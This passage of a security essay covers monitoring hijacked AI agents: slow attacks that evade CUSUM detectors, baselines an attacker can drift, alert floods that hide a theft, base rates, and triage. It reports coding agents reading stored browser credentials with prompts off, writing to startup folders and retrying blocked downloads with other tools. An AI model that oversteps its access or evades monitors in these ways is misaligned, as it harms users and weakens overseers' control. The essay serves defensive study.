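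The second number is much too high, because the formula assumes a change that is large enough compared with the time between false alarms. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, proved that it fails when the attacker makes the change very small. They start from exact formulas for a continuous random signal. With D for the information per day and h for the alert threshold,

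time between false alarms = (eʰ − h − 1) / D

detection delay = (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / D

The team picks h so that the first formula gives 1,000 days, then uses the same h in the second. Daily denials are counts, not a continuous signal, so the results below are still approximate.

| Extra denials a day | Delay by the common approximation | Delay by the exact formulas | Extra denials before the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
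| 1 | 32 days | 20 days | 20 |
| 0.2 | 710 days | 170 days | 34 |
| 0.1 | 2,800 days | 330 days | 33 |
| 0.01 | 277,000 days | 870 days | 9 |

The approximation gives meaningless results in the lower rows, because a detector that raises a false alarm every 1,000 days on average will raise some alert within about that time, with or without an attack.

Slow attacks are hard for any detector because the evidence per day falls with the square of the extra rate of denials. An attacker who halves a small extra rate leaves about a quarter as much evidence. CUSUM is already the best possible rule in this setting, so a different algorithm wouldn't help. Improving detection requires either accepting more false alarms or measuring something else about the agent.

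But slowing down helps the attacker only up to a point. Going from one extra denial a day to 0.2 gives the attacker more than eight times as long before detection, but raises the total only from 20 attempts to 34. Below about 0.15 a day, the total starts to fall. Ramtin and colleagues found more generally that the total damage before detection is greatest at an intermediate rate, and that this maximum grows only with the square root of the time between false alarms. If the team in the example wanted one false alarm per 4,000 days instead of 1,000, the attacker's best total would roughly double, from about 35 attempts to 70.

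Thirty-five attempts over most of a year is far fewer than the 96 a day that AegisAgent's risk-tier rule leaves unreported. The attacker in the earlier example needed 200 refused attempts to find an action that the gateway allows, and an ideal CUSUM for each agent would, on average, trigger an alert long before that. But an attacker with 100 agents could still spread attempts across 100 separate totals. At one false alarm per agent every 1,000 days, a company with 1,000 agents would get one a day, which a security team can probably handle.

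An attacker can also adapt to the detector. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), Ramtin, Nain and Towsley consider an attacker who knows how many false alarms the defenders accept and sets the attack's rate accordingly. They call the attacker covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms, which means an alert during an attack comes hardly sooner than a false one would.

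The table is also a best case, because it assumes the team has tuned CUSUM to the attacker's exact rate. A detector tuned to one extra denial a day does badly against an attack that adds 0.2 a day. The average daily evidence is 0.405 × 2.2 − 1, or −0.11, so the sum keeps returning to zero despite the attack.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses a test that doesn't require guessing the rate of unsafe events. The test computes a likelihood ratio for each of many possible rates, averages them, and revokes the agent's permission to operate when the average gets too high. The guarantee on false alarms doesn't require events to be independent, which matters because agents' denials come in clusters. But the team has to declare in advance how often unsafe events may happen, and the test can't distinguish an attacker who stays at or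 below that rate from a normal agent.

### Risk scores that add up over weeks

Companies rarely run these tests in their pure form. More often, they give each odd event points and add them up for each user or agent. Suppose a denial scores 5 points, a sensitive read 10 and an email to an outside address 10, and a total of 100 points within 30 days triggers an alert. Each theft by the archive agent then scores 20 points, so the fifth within 30 days triggers an alert. The main advantage over counting denials is that this method can detect an attack even when the gateway allows every step.

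An archive agent that sends records to an outside auditor every Tuesday also scores 20 points a week, and some 30-day periods contain five Tuesdays, which brings it to 100. The score is a weighted frequency rule, so it has the same kind of limit as AegisAgent's rules. If points never expired, attackers could not stay below 100 by acting slowly, but every agent would eventually reach it.

CUSUM deals with this by subtracting the normal amount of risk. *SafeDream* (2026) applies this to conversations in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules over many turns. It gives each turn a risk score, subtracts the average score of harmless conversations and adds the difference to a running total that can't fall below zero. If the total is in a grey zone below the alert threshold, the system checks more closely before it decides. An agent monitor could do the same and save its closer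 checks for agents whose totals have been rising slowly.

*Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) applies a similar sum to agents, to detect prompt injections that work gradually over many steps. The paper says that its monitor has no calibrated false-alarm rate. Without one, a team can't calculate a detection delay like those in the table above. The sum also can't reveal an attack if every step looks completely normal, because each step then scores zero.

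The sums take little memory. *SweepSketch* caps each one at 65,535 so that it fits into two bytes. The sequential test needs more memory because it keeps a list of the addresses each host has tried. Jung and colleagues warn that an attacker could fill that memory with a flood of fake addresses and then scan undetected. This is harder with agents because an attacker can't invent identities that the gateway accepts. But if a company gives its agents a new identity for every task, each sum restarts at zero and can't accumulate evidence of a slow attack across tasks.

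The records behind the sums take up far more space. If an alert comes after 170 days, the analyst needs the events from all 170 days to find out what happened. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would know that the total was high but not what caused it.

### Baselines that drift with the attacker

A team can have software learn what each agent normally does and report departures from it, instead of assigning points by hand. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, a post for the software maker Splunk, Sharad compares AI agents to employees with valid credentials. Credentials show who acted and permissions show whether the action was allowed, but neither shows whether the action was expected. An unusual tool or a sudden change in how often an agent acts might reveal unexpected behavior. Splunk sells this kind of analysis, and the only success the post mentions comes from a simulated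 attack in a training session.

Sharad also warns against judging an agent by a baseline made for something else. Agents work so fast that a baseline of human behavior sets off a flood of false alarms, while a baseline for ordinary automation may miss a hijacked agent. Each agent therefore needs its own baseline, which takes time to learn, and the agent should not be under attack during that time.

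The more serious weakness is that a baseline has to adapt as the agent's work changes, which lets a patient attacker shift it. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) says that the baselines in Wazuh and OpenSearch, two widely used monitoring products, detect abrupt changes well but may become less sensitive when odd behaviour persists, because that behaviour becomes part of the baseline.

Suppose a monitor compares an agent's activity today with its average over the last 30 days and raises an alert when it reaches 50% above that average. If the activity grows by 1% a day, it stays about 16% above the average and never triggers an alert. After 100 days, the agent is doing 2.7 times as much as at the start.

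A fixed baseline would catch this after about 41 days. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes this kind of comparison, between what users currently send to a system and a vetted reference set. But legitimate work changes too. An agent that gets new tools or more customers will soon exceed an old baseline every day, and somebody has to decide whether to reset it. If they reset it without looking closely, the attacker's activity becomes part of the baseline. It probably makes sense to use both, with the moving baseline for sudden changes and the fixed one for a review every few months.

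Published results for learned detectors are also hard to apply to real agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares the test data used for several detectors, in which attacks or other anomalies made up between 16.5% and 81.2% of cases. In a real company they might be one in 10,000. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly reports 1% of normal runs would do very well on a test set that is half attacks, but at one attack in 10,000 runs, about 99 of every 100 alerts would be false.

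## Floods of false alarms as cover for an attack

Most false alarms are accidents, but an attacker can cause them on purpose. This was easy with early network detectors, which raised an alarm for any packet that looked like part of an attack, even if no attack was under way.

### Stick, Snot and the Snort detector

Snort compares network traffic with signatures, patterns taken from known attacks. Until mid-2001 it mostly checked each packet on its own, so a stray packet that matched a signature raised an alarm even if it could do no harm. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, built a test tool that could trigger nearly all of Snort's signatures, producing several hundred different alarms. They didn't release the tool, but they knew of three others like it, including Snot and Stick.

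Stick caused the most concern. Its author, Coretez Giovanni, wrote on a mailing list that it set off about 250 alarms a second. Snort then used all of its computer's processing power and began to drop packets, so some traffic went through unchecked. RealSecure, a popular commercial detector, failed after two seconds. Habu (2001), in *Is Stick not dangerous?*, reported that Snort crashed after about 20 seconds. These are individual reports without much detail, but Internet Security Systems, which made RealSecure, took the problem seriously enough to release two fixes.

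The US government also took the threat seriously. Krebs (2001), in *Intrusion Detection Systems*, reported on 15 March that the National Infrastructure Protection Center, part of the FBI, had issued a warning. The warning, preserved in LinuxSecurity's *NIPC Alert*, describes an attack in which a flood disables the detector and the intruder then exploits an unrelated weakness. It names no victims, and Patton and colleagues couldn't tell whether anyone was already using such floods in real attacks.

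A flood can defeat the monitoring in two ways. If the detector crashes or drops packets, it may miss the real attack. If it keeps up, it reports the real attack among thousands of false alarms, where an analyst has to find it. Many analysts already had too many alerts to read. According to ;login: (2001), a magazine for system administrators, one Snort user saw tens of thousands of alerts a day even with carefully trimmed rules. At 250 alarms a second, Stick could add another 30,000 in two minutes.

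Patton and colleagues expected competent administrators to recognize a flood as obvious as Stick's, and were more worried about subtler uses of false alarms. In what they call a target conditioning attack, the attacker repeats some harmless activity until the administrator has investigated it, marked it as a false alarm and started to ignore it. The attacker then uses the same activity to break in. This takes patience but doesn't require a flood. An attacker could also forge the source of the alarms to frame somebody else, or plant so many that nobody believes the log. Their experiment showed only that they could trigger the alarms, and didn't test whether administrators would be fooled by these tactics.

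### Tracking real connections

Martin Roesch, who wrote Snort, believed that the ISS fix only stopped RealSecure from crashing. If he was right, the fix solved the capacity problem but left the analysts with all the false alarms.

Giovanni said that detectors need more context to remove the false alarms, in a news report that security curmudgeon (2001) forwarded to a mailing list in *IDS Stress Test Utility called 'Stick'*. He said they should check whether the events before and after an alarm confirm that the attack is real.

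For much network traffic, such a check is simple. Web and mail servers use TCP, a protocol in which two computers exchange opening messages before sending data. The server replies to the source address in the first packet. Senders who forge that address normally never see the reply, so they can't complete the exchange. Patton and colleagues therefore proposed that detectors look for the opening exchange before raising an alarm.

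In *Snort 1.8 released*, Roesch (2001) announced a version with this feature on 9 July, less than four months after the government's warning. Users had to switch on the strict setting, which makes Snort raise TCP alarms only if the opening exchange is complete or both sides have sent traffic. Roesch wrote that Snort then ignores Stick's and Snot's TCP packets completely. Unlike a higher alarm threshold, the setting removes forged alarms without hiding an attack that uses a real connection.

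The method doesn't help with UDP, a simpler protocol that computers use to look up internet addresses, because UDP has no opening exchange. Tracking connections also takes memory. Roesch estimated that Snort could track more than 64,000 at once, and Snort discards inactive ones when its memory fills up. An attacker can still cause false alarms over real connections, but only from an address that receives replies, which gives investigators a machine to look for.

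Connection tracking is still the standard defence. Cisco's *State-Related TCP Exploits*, a page of firewall documentation last updated in July 2025, recommends it against Stick and Snot. Cisco also advises against reporting every packet that doesn't belong to a connection, because the reports themselves would overload the system. An alert about a flood is therefore useful only if it covers the whole flood rather than a single packet.

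### Email floods before a ransomware attack

The best-documented use of a flood in real intrusions involves email. Microsoft (2024) describes how a criminal group it calls Storm-1811 got into companies in spring 2024. In some cases, the group first filled an employee's inbox with unwanted subscription emails. Someone then phoned the employee, claimed to work in IT support and offered to fix the spam. If the employee agreed, the caller had them open Quick Assist, a Windows program for remote help, and took control of the computer. In several cases, the group went on to infect the company's network with Black Basta, a type of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment.

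*#StopRansomware* (2024), an advisory from the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and two other bodies, describes the same sequence. It says Black Basta had affected over 500 organizations by May 2024. That count covers every method of attack, and the advisory dates the email floods to that same month, so we can't tell from it how often the floods worked.

*Week 44* (2024), a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports a case in which the victim received 50 to 100 emails a minute. The attackers wanted the victim to notice the flood and accept help with it. The bulletin distinguishes this purpose from that of floods meant to bury important messages. *Protection Against Email Bombs with Microsoft Defender for Office 365* (Gandhi, 2025) gives emails that point to a security breach as an example of such messages.

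The two kinds of flood need different defences. Sorting the mail properly may be enough to find a message hidden by a flood, but noticing a flood that wears a person down doesn't help, because the attack depends on how the person reacts. Help Net Security's *Microsoft introduces protection against email bombing* quotes Gandhi as explaining that the flood makes the offer of help seem urgent and legitimate. The Black Basta cases are good evidence that floods can wear people down, but they don't show that a flood hid an alert from a security team.

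Defenders can use the flood as a warning. In 2024, Microsoft published a search that compares the number of emails each person receives per hour with the expected number and reports large jumps. In the summer of 2025, Microsoft added automatic detection, which moves the flood to the junk folder, according to a company notice (Microsoft, 2025). This also makes the phone call less convincing, because the caller no longer has much of a problem to fix.

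Microsoft's software can also connect a flood with what follows it. *Protection against multi-modal attacks with Microsoft Defender* (birchj, 2025) describes how the software links events in email, Teams, user accounts and devices. A Teams call from an unknown "Help Desk" may be harmless, but it is much more suspicious an hour after an email flood. *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (Microsoft, 2026) puts weekly malicious call attempts on Teams at nearly ten times their mid-2025 level, though many of those calls may not have followed a flood.

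AI agents can cause both floods that hide an attack and floods that wear people down. A deny storm mostly hides things, because nobody has to make a decision when a call is denied. When the gateway holds calls for approval, a flood of requests can wear down the person who has to answer them. A deny storm might also do this if a developer gets tired of an agent that keeps failing and gives it the permission it lacks, in which case the attacker would no longer need to hide anything.

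### A deny storm points to its source

Stick's floods were hard to trace because they used forged addresses. An agent, however, has to authenticate to the gateway, so even if it causes 6,000 denials, each one carries an identity that the gateway has checked.

This is why a deny storm deserves its own alert. Patton and colleagues similarly suggested in 2001 that many denials at a network's edge router could reveal a flood that started inside the network. AegisAgent's deny-storm rule applies this idea to each agent and raises one alert for the whole burst. An attacker who uses the same agent for the storm and the theft takes a big risk, because analysts investigating the storm will look at the log that also contains the theft.

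Agent monitors are less likely than Snort to fail for lack of capacity. Even 6,000 denials an hour is fewer than two a second, compared with Stick's 250 a second. Kumar lists floods meant to destroy evidence as a low-likelihood threat to AegisAgent. If the gateway can't write its records, it blocks critical actions. If a flood stopped the detection rules from running, the gateway would still check each call, but nobody would get alerts about suspicious patterns.

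### One theft among 6,000 denials

Suppose a hijacked agent causes 6,000 denials in an hour. During that hour it also reads sensitive data and sends it to an external destination, which triggers one alert from a sequence rule. An analyst needs five minutes to review each item in the queue.

| Handling of alerts | Items in the queue | Review time | The alert about the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert per event | 6,001 | 500 hours | Somewhere among 6,000 denials |
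| Silence the agent after its first alert | 1 | 5 minutes | Lost |
| Group by agent | 1 | 5 minutes | Inside the deny-storm incident |
| Group by agent and rule | 2 | 10 minutes | An incident of its own |

With one alert per event, a single analyst would need more than 12 working weeks to clear the queue. If the theft happens halfway through the hour and the analyst works in order, they will spend 250 hours on denials before reaching it. Sorting by severity would avoid this delay if the theft ranked above a denial. But alerts about a sensitive read and an external write often turn out to be about invoices, so the team may have lowered their severity.

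Suppression means muting the alerts that an agent triggers. It is tempting because almost all of these alerts are false alarms. An attacker only has to set off a flood of false alarms before the theft, so that the agent's alerts are already muted when the theft triggers one and nobody sees it.

The team could instead silence only repeated denial alerts from that agent. That would keep the alert about the theft and leave the same two items as grouping by agent and rule, but it could still lose evidence. Suppose 5,990 of the denials are for the same failed update and the other ten are for attempts to open the payroll database. The analyst would see only the first alert, which is about the update. A grouped incident can list both actions and how often the agent tried each, and the software can bring it back to the analyst's attention when a new action appears.

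Kumar plans to test that AegisAgent groups repeated alerts without dropping any. But the rate limit on alerts would suppress some of them if the software discards those over the limit.

Grouping by both agent and rule keeps the theft separate from the storm and from harmless invoices. If the software groups only by agent, the theft ends up inside an incident that looks like a retry loop, and an analyst might close it without reading further. If it groups only by rule, the theft is grouped with all the harmless invoices that other agents sent that day.

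The storm can also raise the priority of the other incident. Suppose one in 1,000 alerts about a sensitive read and an external write is a real theft, and a deny storm from the same agent accompanies half of the thefts but only 1% of the harmless cases. Because a storm is 50 times as likely to accompany a theft as a harmless case, it raises the probability of theft from 0.1% to about 5%. An analyst should open that incident first, even though it is still probably harmless. If the company's agents are so buggy that storms accompany 10% of the harmless cases, the probability rises only to about 0.5%.

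### Stolen and numerous identities

If a thief causes the flood of denials with a stolen token, an analyst who looks for a bug in the agent's code will find nothing. Such a flood resembles the false alarms with forged sources that Patton and colleagues described. Freezing the agent's identity would still stop the thief.

Kumar considers a related attack, in which someone forges or replays events to frame an agent. AegisAgent checks events against the gateway's own chain of records. That should catch invented events, but a call made with a stolen token leaves a genuine record. Kumar's countermeasures against theft include short-lived credentials and signed requests, which make a stolen token less useful.

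An attacker with two identities can use one for the storm and the other for the theft. Grouping by agent and rule still produces two incidents, but they now concern different agents, so the storm no longer raises the priority of the theft. Linking incidents that happen at about the same time would help little in a large deployment. If each of 1,000 agents has one accidental storm a month, at random times, about three quarters of all hours contain at least one storm, so most alerts would be linked to one. It would be better to link incidents when both agents share something specific, such as a document from the same stranger.

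More identities also make grouping less effective. If 100 agents each cause 60 denials in a single burst, grouping by agent and rule leaves 100 deny-storm incidents and one theft. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than eight hours. If each agent instead spreads its 60 denials evenly over the hour, none reaches AegisAgent's deny-storm threshold. The console then shows only the theft, but a team that relies on Slack would have to find it among 6,000 denial messages.

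For the 100 bursts, the software could add a second level of grouping that merges deny-storm incidents from the same hour into one and keeps each agent's details. This brings the queue back down to two items. The analyst then has to find out what the 100 agents have in common, which could be an attacker or a policy change that removed a permission they all needed.

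## Why analysts miss real alerts, and what coding agents add to the load

A security team can miss a real alert even when nobody is deliberately flooding the team with alerts. On an ordinary day, nearly all of its alerts concern harmless events, even if its detectors are very accurate, because so few events are attacks.

### The base-rate argument

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used a medical test to explain the problem. The test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. The rates match those in the earlier example of a detector for hijacked agents, so only about one positive result in 100 is real. Most people guess a much higher number because they consider the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is.

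Axelsson then imagined an office with a few dozen computers and about 100,000 logged events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. A longer version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000.

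The same calculation works for AI agents. A company with 1,000 agents that each do 20 tasks a day, at 50 tool calls per task, has a million tool calls a day. Suppose 10 of them are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious calls and wrongly reports 0.1% of harmless ones. It then raises about 1,000 false alerts a day and 10 true ones. In general,

share of alerts that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

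where p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Half of the alerts are real when p × d equals (1 − p) × f. With these numbers, that happens when f is 0.0000099, or about 1 in 100,000.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share that are real | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% | 84 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 9% | 9 hours |
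| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 50% | 1.7 hours |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one true alert every ten days, while a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate would remove 900 false alerts a day. The company might do better with a detector that catches half of the malicious calls, if it raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones. Analysts would then get 5 true alerts and 10 false ones a day. An attack that needs several malicious calls also gives the detector several chances to catch it, though the detector may well miss every call for the same reason.

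The required false-alarm rate depends on what the detector judges. Axelsson counted ten log records as one event, and acknowledged that a more detailed study would use different units for different attacks. A detector that judged whole tasks instead of single calls would make 20,000 decisions a day. If all ten malicious calls belonged to one task, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000 tasks for an alarm to be as likely real as false. That limit is looser than the one for single calls, but it may be no easier to meet, because each harmless task contains 50 calls that might look suspicious.

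Nobody had tested how many false alarms a security analyst will tolerate, so Axelsson turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, and concluded that most people would lose faith in a detector once half of its alarms were false. That is a guess based on other industries, and real security teams keep working when much more than half of their alarms are false.

### Correct alerts about harmless behaviour

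Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. They recruited through senior managers, so the sample isn't random, and most interviewees worked in the UK.

Fourteen of the 20 survey participants agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and only two disagreed. Yet only six agreed that current intrusion detectors are inadequate, while seven disagreed.

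The 99% in the title is an estimate one lead analyst gave in an interview. The researchers concluded that most of those alarms were correct alerts about harmless behaviour, which another participant called benign triggers. For example, one manager described a flood of alerts about outdated versions of Java. The versions did have security holes, but the companies knew this and kept using those versions.

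A false alarm in the strict sense reports something that didn't happen. The same manager had a customer who sold a kind of table called a "drop table". Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Fixing a false alarm like this requires a better rule. The rule behind the Java alerts already works, but the analyst needs to know what the company has decided to tolerate.

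*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) added a category for attacks that fail. Its four categories also fit the alerts from an agent monitor.

| Category | Meaning | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | An attacker got in or did damage | A hijacked agent emails customer records to an outsider |
| Attack attempt | An attacker tried and failed | The gateway refuses the hijacked agent's email |
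| Benign trigger | The rule matched correctly, but the behaviour had a good reason | A billing agent reads customer records and emails an invoice |
| False alarm | The rule took harmless activity for an attack | AegisAgent's name search takes two notifications for a theft |

Failed attempts matter more with agents than on an ordinary network. When an outsider's attempt to break in from the internet is blocked, the outsider has gained nothing, and analysts can usually move on. But when the gateway refuses a call from a hijacked agent, the attacker still controls an agent inside the company and can try something else.

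Benign triggers count as false alarms in Axelsson's calculation, because no intrusion took place. A detector can therefore follow its rules perfectly and still have a very high false-alarm rate.

### Four years of alerts at one centre

Yang and colleagues measured how common each kind of alert is by analysing 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering April 2018 to July 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% were failed attempts, and only 0.01% were related to a successful attack.

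Even 0.01% is more than 11,000 alerts, but the centre had only 11 successful attacks in that period. A single attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021, an intruder broke into a database server and used it to attack other computers. The researchers linked 1,101 alerts to this attack, and 1,069 of them were for the same kind of login attempt. Grouping alerts would have helped a lot here, but not with four of the 11 attacks, which these network alerts couldn't reveal at all.

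The team coped better than Axelsson would have predicted. Over 20 years it recorded 227 successful attacks and detected 66% of them on the same day, although the investigations that followed took 53 days on average. The count excludes attacks that nobody noticed, so if there were any, the real detection rate is lower. The team also had help from software, which from 2020 handled some alerts automatically, for instance by blocking the address behind them.

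These numbers come from one research centre with an unusually open network, where outsiders connect from all over the world, and they exclude alerts from software on individual computers. A company whose agents work behind a gateway would probably see fewer failed attempts from strangers and a larger share of benign triggers.

### Why analysts dismiss a real alert

Axelsson's argument shows why an analyst should expect most alerts to be harmless. To spot the exceptions, the analyst needs to know what is normal at that company, but often nobody has told them. One participant in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues described a surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Neither the analysts nor the networking team sitting next to them had known about the tool.

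Analysts also complained about detectors that don't explain their alarms. A one-sentence description leaves them to work out what the rule was looking for, and some said they no longer respect such alarms. Managers can make this worse by judging analysts on how many cases they close. But analysts who monitor other companies' networks tend to pass on anything suspicious because they are afraid of missing something, which leaves the customer to sort through the harmless alerts.

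In the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target, a malware detector that the company had recently bought for $1.6 million correctly reported the thieves' program. The security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff there may not have trusted the new tool. Target's security staff had also switched off the detector's automatic deletion of malicious files, which is common because a mistaken deletion can interrupt the business.

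Analysts who know their own network well still make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre alarms from that centre. The employees judged 83% of them correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. Suppose analysts reviewed the 1,010 alerts a day from the example above and judged 83% of both the real and the harmless ones correctly. They would dismiss about two of the ten real alerts and pass on eight, along with 170 harmless ones. Only about one in 20 of the alerts passed on would be real, and the next reviewer might get little help from the first analyst's notes.

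The design of the rules also affects the workload. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that a rule causes significantly more work if it doesn't limit repeated alerts or doesn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that look for a broad characteristic also cause more work, though people write them that way to catch more attacks. AegisAgent's deny-storm rule limits repeated alerts by firing once per storm, but the name search in its sequence rule is extremely broad.

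### Software that screens the alerts

Many researchers have tried to use software to sort alerts before a person sees them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and examines 87 studies closely. Some systems filter out alerts that are probably harmless, and others rank alerts by urgency or group them into incidents. The newest use language models to summarize cases and help with investigations.

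The best filters have performed impressively in reported tests. DeepCASE groups alerts that followed similar sequences of events, so analysts can judge a whole group at once. It cut their workload by about 90% in a test that included alerts from a real company. Another system, which Ban and others tested in 2021, recognized 99.6% of the most critical alerts with a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the same 1 in 100,000 as in the base-rate calculation. But the test covered one organization and used data that other researchers can't get. Ban also co-wrote the survey, although co-authors who hadn't worked on the system graded the evidence for it.

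Suppose a filter removes 90% of the false alerts in the agent example and wrongly removes 2% of the true ones, which is about the most that production systems usually accept. Analysts then get 100 false alerts and 9.7 true ones a day. Review time falls from 84 hours a day to nine, which two people could handle, but the filter removes a true alert about every five days. That seems a good trade if the filter removes no more than 2% of true alerts in practice.

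There are two reasons to doubt that it would. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a few of the studies tested a system in a working security operations centre. Most used public test data or simulations, which may not resemble a company whose software and staff change every month. They also found that studies of filters seldom report defences against an attacker who tries to look harmless. A filter that misses 2% of ordinary attacks could miss far more from an attacker who has learned what it ignores.

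A language model that reads alerts may follow instructions that an attacker has written into a log entry, just as an agent may follow a malicious README file. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested a check for such instructions. The check recognized 94.5% of 200 malicious inputs, compared with 25% for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines.

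One false alarm in 1,000 harmless examples is a measured rate of 0.1%, but a sample that small gives little information about rare errors. To show with reasonable confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless examples without a false alarm. Koutidis and colleagues also limit the damage from a missed attack. Their model can only choose from a short list of responses, such as blocking an address, and separate software checks the details before any response takes effect.

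### Coding agents that look like intruders

Security software on a developer's computer now also has to check what coding agents do. In July 2026, the security company Sophos published *When AI agents look like attackers*, an analysis of the detection rules that these agents triggered on its customers' Windows computers. The data cover seven days in June and include Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

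Sophos counted two kinds of rule hits, which had very different causes. In a blocking hit, the software stops the action, while in a silent hit it lets the action continue and only makes a record, which it can later use to track and group activity.

| Type of behaviour | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Access to passwords and other credentials | 56.2% | Under 10% |
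| Running suspicious commands or programs | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evading detection | Under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Contact with an outside computer, as if for instructions | Under 4.1% | 34.0% |

The largest group of credential hits came from a rule against programs that decrypt the login data saved in a browser, which thieves do to steal accounts. In Sophos' example, Claude Code did this through a popular add-on that lets an agent operate a browser, almost certainly for a harmless purpose. The silent hits mostly came from agents contacting other computers, starting other programs and writing commands in a style that intruders also use.

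An agent that keeps trying after it is blocked can produce several alerts from one harmless goal. Codex tried to install Python by downloading it from the official website with a Windows tool that intruders often misuse. Sophos' software blocked it. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes and then switched to a different tool, which the software also blocked. According to Sophos, this kind of switching once distinguished a human intruder from a simple script. Because harmless agents now do it too, it also weakens the check in AegisAgent's runbook that treats varied denials as a sign of probing.

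Some of the behaviour was harder to excuse. Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos couldn't establish why. Another agent, running with its permission prompts turned off, closed the user's browser and started a script that read the browser's stored credentials. An analyst would have to investigate either case, and might find an attack, a careless user or an agent that chose a bad way to do its job.

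The study doesn't measure how much work these hits make for analysts. Sophos published percentages without the number of computers or alerts behind them. It also counted each computer once per category, so a computer with one hit counts as much as a computer with 1,000. Silent hits may never reach an analyst. Without figures for developers who don't use agents, nobody can tell how many of the hits are new. Seven days of data also can't establish a trend, though Sophos writes that the shift "is not large yet, but the trend line is clear". The company describes the analysis as a "first-pass, short signal dump".

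### Whether agents cause a new kind of fatigue

Some companies that sell agent monitoring say that agents cause a different problem from the familiar one of false alarms. Rozen, who runs the cloud security software company ARMO, calls it "true-positive volume, not false-positive noise" in *How to Reduce Alert Fatigue in AI Agent Detection* (2026). In Rozen's example, a customer-service agent looks up information, calls three other services, writes to a log and replies. Each step is legitimate and leaves real traces in the monitoring. A filter that removed those traces would also remove the evidence of an attack, because a hijacked agent's calls look the same.

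The description is plausible, but the problem is not new. Rozen's "true positives" are benign triggers under another name. Analysts described them to Alahmadi and colleagues in 2022, before coding agents were common, and they made up almost half of the alerts that Yang and colleagues studied. Rozen also uses "events" and "alerts" interchangeably. A call to another service is an event, and it adds to an analyst's workload only if a rule raises an alert about it.

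Sophos provides better evidence of a change, reporting that rules which used to fire almost exclusively on malicious activity now also fire on harmless agents. Suppose a rule against stealing browser passwords raised 20 alerts a month, ten of them real. If coding agents add 190 harmless alerts, the real share falls from 50% to about 5%, even though the rule and the number of attacks haven't changed. Analysts had good reason to trust that rule and may take a while to notice that they no longer should. Or they may notice quickly and start ignoring it, which is worse if the attacks continue.

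Rozen proposes comparing each agent with its own usual behaviour and grouping all the events that follow from one prompt into a single incident. An attack that leaves 12 events would then produce one alert instead of 12, a reduction of 92%. That figure comes from arithmetic, not a test. Rozen also says that customers cut their investigation time by more than 90%, but gives no data. As validation, Rozen cites another security company's integration of the product.

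The 92% also applies only to events that belong together. In the earlier example, 1,000 false alerts a day fall at random among 20,000 tasks, so grouping them by task would only reduce them to about 976. If the ten malicious calls belong to one task, grouping would also reduce the ten true alerts to one, and the share of alerts that are real would fall from 1% to 0.1%. In practice, false alerts do cluster, as Codex's download attempts show, and grouping would help more with those. An incident that shows the prompt and everything the agent did afterwards should also be quicker to judge than a single event. But most of the reduction in analysts' work would have to come from the comparison with usual behaviour, which has to recognize harmless tasks without learning to accept those of a patient attacker.

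A company could also write exceptions for agents it knows. Sophos has already adjusted a rule, more than five years old, that began to fire on the way agents format their commands. Such a change is safe enough if the format was only a weak sign of an attack. Exempting a browser add-on from the rule about saved passwords would be riskier, because a hijacked agent could use the same add-on. If developers need the add-on, the company could allow it only for one agent with a browser profile that holds no real passwords, and keep the rule active everywhere else.

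## Claude Code: permission prompts, an automatic reviewer and a limit on denials

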